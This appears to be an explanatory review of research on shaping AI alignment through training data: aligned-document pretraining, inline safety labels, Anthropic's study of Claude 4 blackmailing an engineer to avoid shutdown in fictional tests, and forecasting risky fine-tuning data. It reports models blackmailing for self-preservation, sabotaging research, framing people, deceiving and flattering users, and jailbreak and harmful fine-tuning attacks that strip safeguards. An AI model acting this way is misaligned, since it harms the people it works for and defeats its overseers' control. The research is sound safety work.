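Adding good examples helped much more than filtering out bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The model's answers to the textbook questions show that it hadn't just memorised an answer for each situation, though the same language model wrote these questions and the others, in the same two-choice format.

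The comparison between adding and filtering wasn't even, however. The filter removed discussion of AI in general, both positive and negative, and nothing about aligned behaviour replaced it. The added documents repeatedly showed an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, in the kinds of situation that the test covered. The practical lesson for developers is still to add good examples, since writing them is also easier than finding every bad one.

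After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The unfiltered model's odds of choosing the misaligned action were roughly eight times the other model's before post-training and five times after it. The prompts differed, so these ratios are only approximate. If the formula for RL applied exactly to this training, the ratio wouldn't have changed.

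However, the post-training was a weak comparison because its safety examples mostly covered toxic requests and dangerous abilities, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch is why the model trained on aligned documents became slightly more misaligned after post-training in some tests. The documents might add less if a company's post-training did cover deception.

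Developers may not need to add the documents from the beginning either. The team took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from aligned documents. After post-training, its misalignment rate was only two percentage points higher than that of the model trained on ten times as many of these documents throughout pretraining. Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, so adding the documents late means developers can adjust the method with much less computing.

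The documents lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The team couldn't afford to repeat its runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance. The team also found that the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

### A verdict every hundred words

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) argues that even perfectly safe text isn't enough to make a model safe. In MedSafetyWorld, the paper's synthetic environment, every fact connects a drug with a health outcome. A user may ask what a drug does, even if the answer is heart failure, because people need to know about side effects. The only forbidden question is which drug would cause a harmful outcome.

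The researchers removed every text that answered the forbidden question and kept the ones about side effects. After safety training, the model still gave forbidden answers to 30.6% of attacks that wrote the start of its response, and to 43.2% of requests after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned that drug B causes heart failure, so it could work backwards from heart failure to drug B. Rewriting the forbidden texts as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates of forbidden answers, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes cut both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

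Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains the model to label text as safe or unsafe as it processes it. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe, with a category of harm, and the label goes into the document after the passage. An unsafe label also ends the document, which trains the model to stop there. In the synthetic world, this cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions.

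They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model was trained with the labels in both pretraining and post-training, and another only in post-training. The model with labels in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other, though slightly more of the responses it flagged were safe. During long fine-tuning on harmful examples, it also kept checking responses for much longer than the other model, which soon stopped.

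That durability depends on the company keeping control of the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data, then started each answer with the marker that opens a safety verdict. With neither measure, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for open-weight models.

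They also tested the model from *Safety Pretraining*. After harmful fine-tuning, more than 75% of harmful requests succeeded, and more than 60% did even with SafeBeam. The model got the 30 mixed-in examples but not the opening marker, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Even so, building safety into the pretraining data didn't stop harmful fine-tuning from removing it.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

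In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this.

They considered three explanations. Anthropic's behavioural training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, or its training in other skills might have generalised badly. They think the third is largely right: safety training had gaps, and the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it had learned from pretraining text. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of chats without tools, but the tests put the model in charge of a company's email. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as a fictional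 AI would.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI character in the story wasn't called Claude, as if some of its safety training applied only to that name. The team also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

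The stories could have reduced misalignment even if the prior didn't cause it, so their success doesn't prove that it did. Kutasov and colleagues rule out the other two explanations partly because misalignment kept falling during RL. But they ran that RL only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether RL on coding or other skills could have caused the misalignment.

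### Training on reasons

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, but doesn't take it. This training reduced the model's average rate of misaligned actions on the tests only from 22% to 15%.

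The assistant in those transcripts often just ignored the unethical option. So the researchers generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, then removed the instruction before training. In these, the assistant explained why it wouldn't take that option. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

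They got a similar result from 3 million tokens of very different data, chats in which the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The assistant gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. By far the most important step in making this data was having a model reread each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

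The effect of the advice data is more convincing because the data is less like the tests. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. If Anthropic had looked only at the blackmail test, it would have thought the problem was solved.

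### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written documents in the style of pretraining text. Their documents described the constitution and how Claude behaves. They also included stories about AIs acting well, with narration of what the character was thinking. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

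That result can't be compared directly with the 3% from better-reasoned responses, because the 65% comes from one test on a model with only light chat training, while the 22% is an average of three tests on a finished Claude model. The team found that the benefits of documents, chat examples and varied RL tasks add to one another.

They also turned the documents into questions and answers, and found that models learned facts about the constitution better from the original documents. They suggest that models are used to taking in facts from documents, whereas chat examples mostly teach them how to answer. A model trained on chats about the constitution might learn only that the assistant makes certain claims about it.

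To see whether the effect would last, the researchers gave four versions of a small Claude model the same RL for harmlessness. They had first trained three of them on the constitution documents, while the fourth had only general training. The three scored better than the fourth on the team's measures of alignment from the start of RL to the end.

Anthropic did all of this after pretraining, adding the documents to already pretrained base models before the chat stage. The documents have the form of pretraining data, but their timing and purpose are closer to those of alignment training, and Anthropic can revise them without pretraining again.

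Anthropic has used these methods in all its production models since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the misalignment tests. It changed other parts of its training at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the documents. Anthropic also wrote the tests and ran them itself. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and they want other companies to try to replicate the results. They also found that a trained model answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, so even after this training it doesn't fully identify with the character that the documents describe.

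### Does the effect last?

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) refers to a large body of work in which training on synthetic data before post-training led to more robustly aligned models. It cites Korbak and colleagues and *Alignment Pretraining*, among others, so this summarizes much the same evidence.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In some of the studies it reviews, the benefits persist through RL. In one, they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement in realistic chats or agent tasks. In another, the effects were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), on trying to teach models compassion for animals through documents, raises a similar concern that later training will erase the values.

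The results so far probably depend on what the later training rewards. Anthropic trained on its documents and then used RL for harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction. Months of RL on programming tasks might push in a different direction or leave the behaviour unchanged. Tice and colleagues used no RL. According to an Alignment Forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards their level of alignment before post-training, so those given only positive documents became more aligned. The paper itself reports that tendencies from pretraining persist through such fine-tuning.

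The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks pretraining has a minor influence on a model's overall alignment and post-training matters much more. That could be true of the most heavily trained agents without contradicting the small-model results. Beam's largest RL run took as long as its pretraining, whereas the models in *Alignment Pretraining* had no RL that could counter the influence of their pretraining data.

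### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Conversely, data mitigation can be applied in post-training. Li, Li and colleagues filtered fine-tuning data to remove examples likely to weaken refusals. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for examples that could make a model misbehave more broadly, for instance by flattering or deceiving users.

Their system predicts, before fine-tuning begins, whether it will increase a given kind of misbehaviour. An AI auditor reads the dataset and writes a report on its bad patterns. A second model uses the report to rate how consistently the data pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour, and the highest rating is used as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts. A simple statistical model then combines the rating for the given misbehaviour, the highest rating, how common that misbehaviour usually is, and how often the target model already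 shows it.

Given one case where the problem appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% for the best general-purpose model the researchers asked directly. They tested the system on datasets it hadn't seen, with target models stronger than any it had learned from.

Chen and colleagues gave the forecasts to a classifier, which used them to remove suspect examples. They tested this filter on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data caused the least misalignment in all four target models, though in one model it tied with data filtered by an ordinary classifier. Deleting half the conversations at random was the worst option for three of the four. But the filter had mixed results when compared with deleting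 the same number of conversations at random.

The evidence from open-ended conversations was even weaker. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, with overlapping margins of error. The tests also covered only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets. Forecasting which datasets are risky seems to work fairly well, but identifying the individual examples responsible is harder.

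### By stage or by effect?

These methods don't fit neatly into the usual division between data mitigation and alignment training. The table sorts some of them, along with earlier examples, by when they happen and what they mainly change.

| Stage | Mainly what a model can do | Mainly what it tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Removing text on biological threats | Adding refusals or documents about aligned AI |
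| Between pretraining and chat training | Removing hacking material | Adding documents about a constitution |
| Post-training | Removing hacking tasks from RL | Training refusals, filtering examples of flattery |

Data work appears in every row and both columns, so knowing that a safeguard is a data mitigation reveals little about which harm it can prevent. The columns are more useful for planning safeguards because they show whether an attacker has to supply missing knowledge or only get past a trained tendency. In these experiments, jailbreaks and fine-tuning could often overcome a trained tendency even when it came from pretraining.

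What a model knows and how it behaves aren't perfectly separate. Rewriting a page on lynching changes both the facts a model reads and the attitude the page takes toward them. Documents about a constitution teach facts that then change the model's behaviour. Labelling passages as unsafe teaches the model to recognise harm, which it uses to stop itself.

The training stage still matters for cost, and sometimes for how long a safeguard lasts. The habit of checking for harm, for example, lasted longer when the model learned it in both stages. But the stage doesn't determine which tests a safeguard needs. A refusal dialogue in the pretraining data is meant to change behaviour, so the developer should test the resulting refusals against the same jailbreaks and fine-tuning as refusals learned in SFT.
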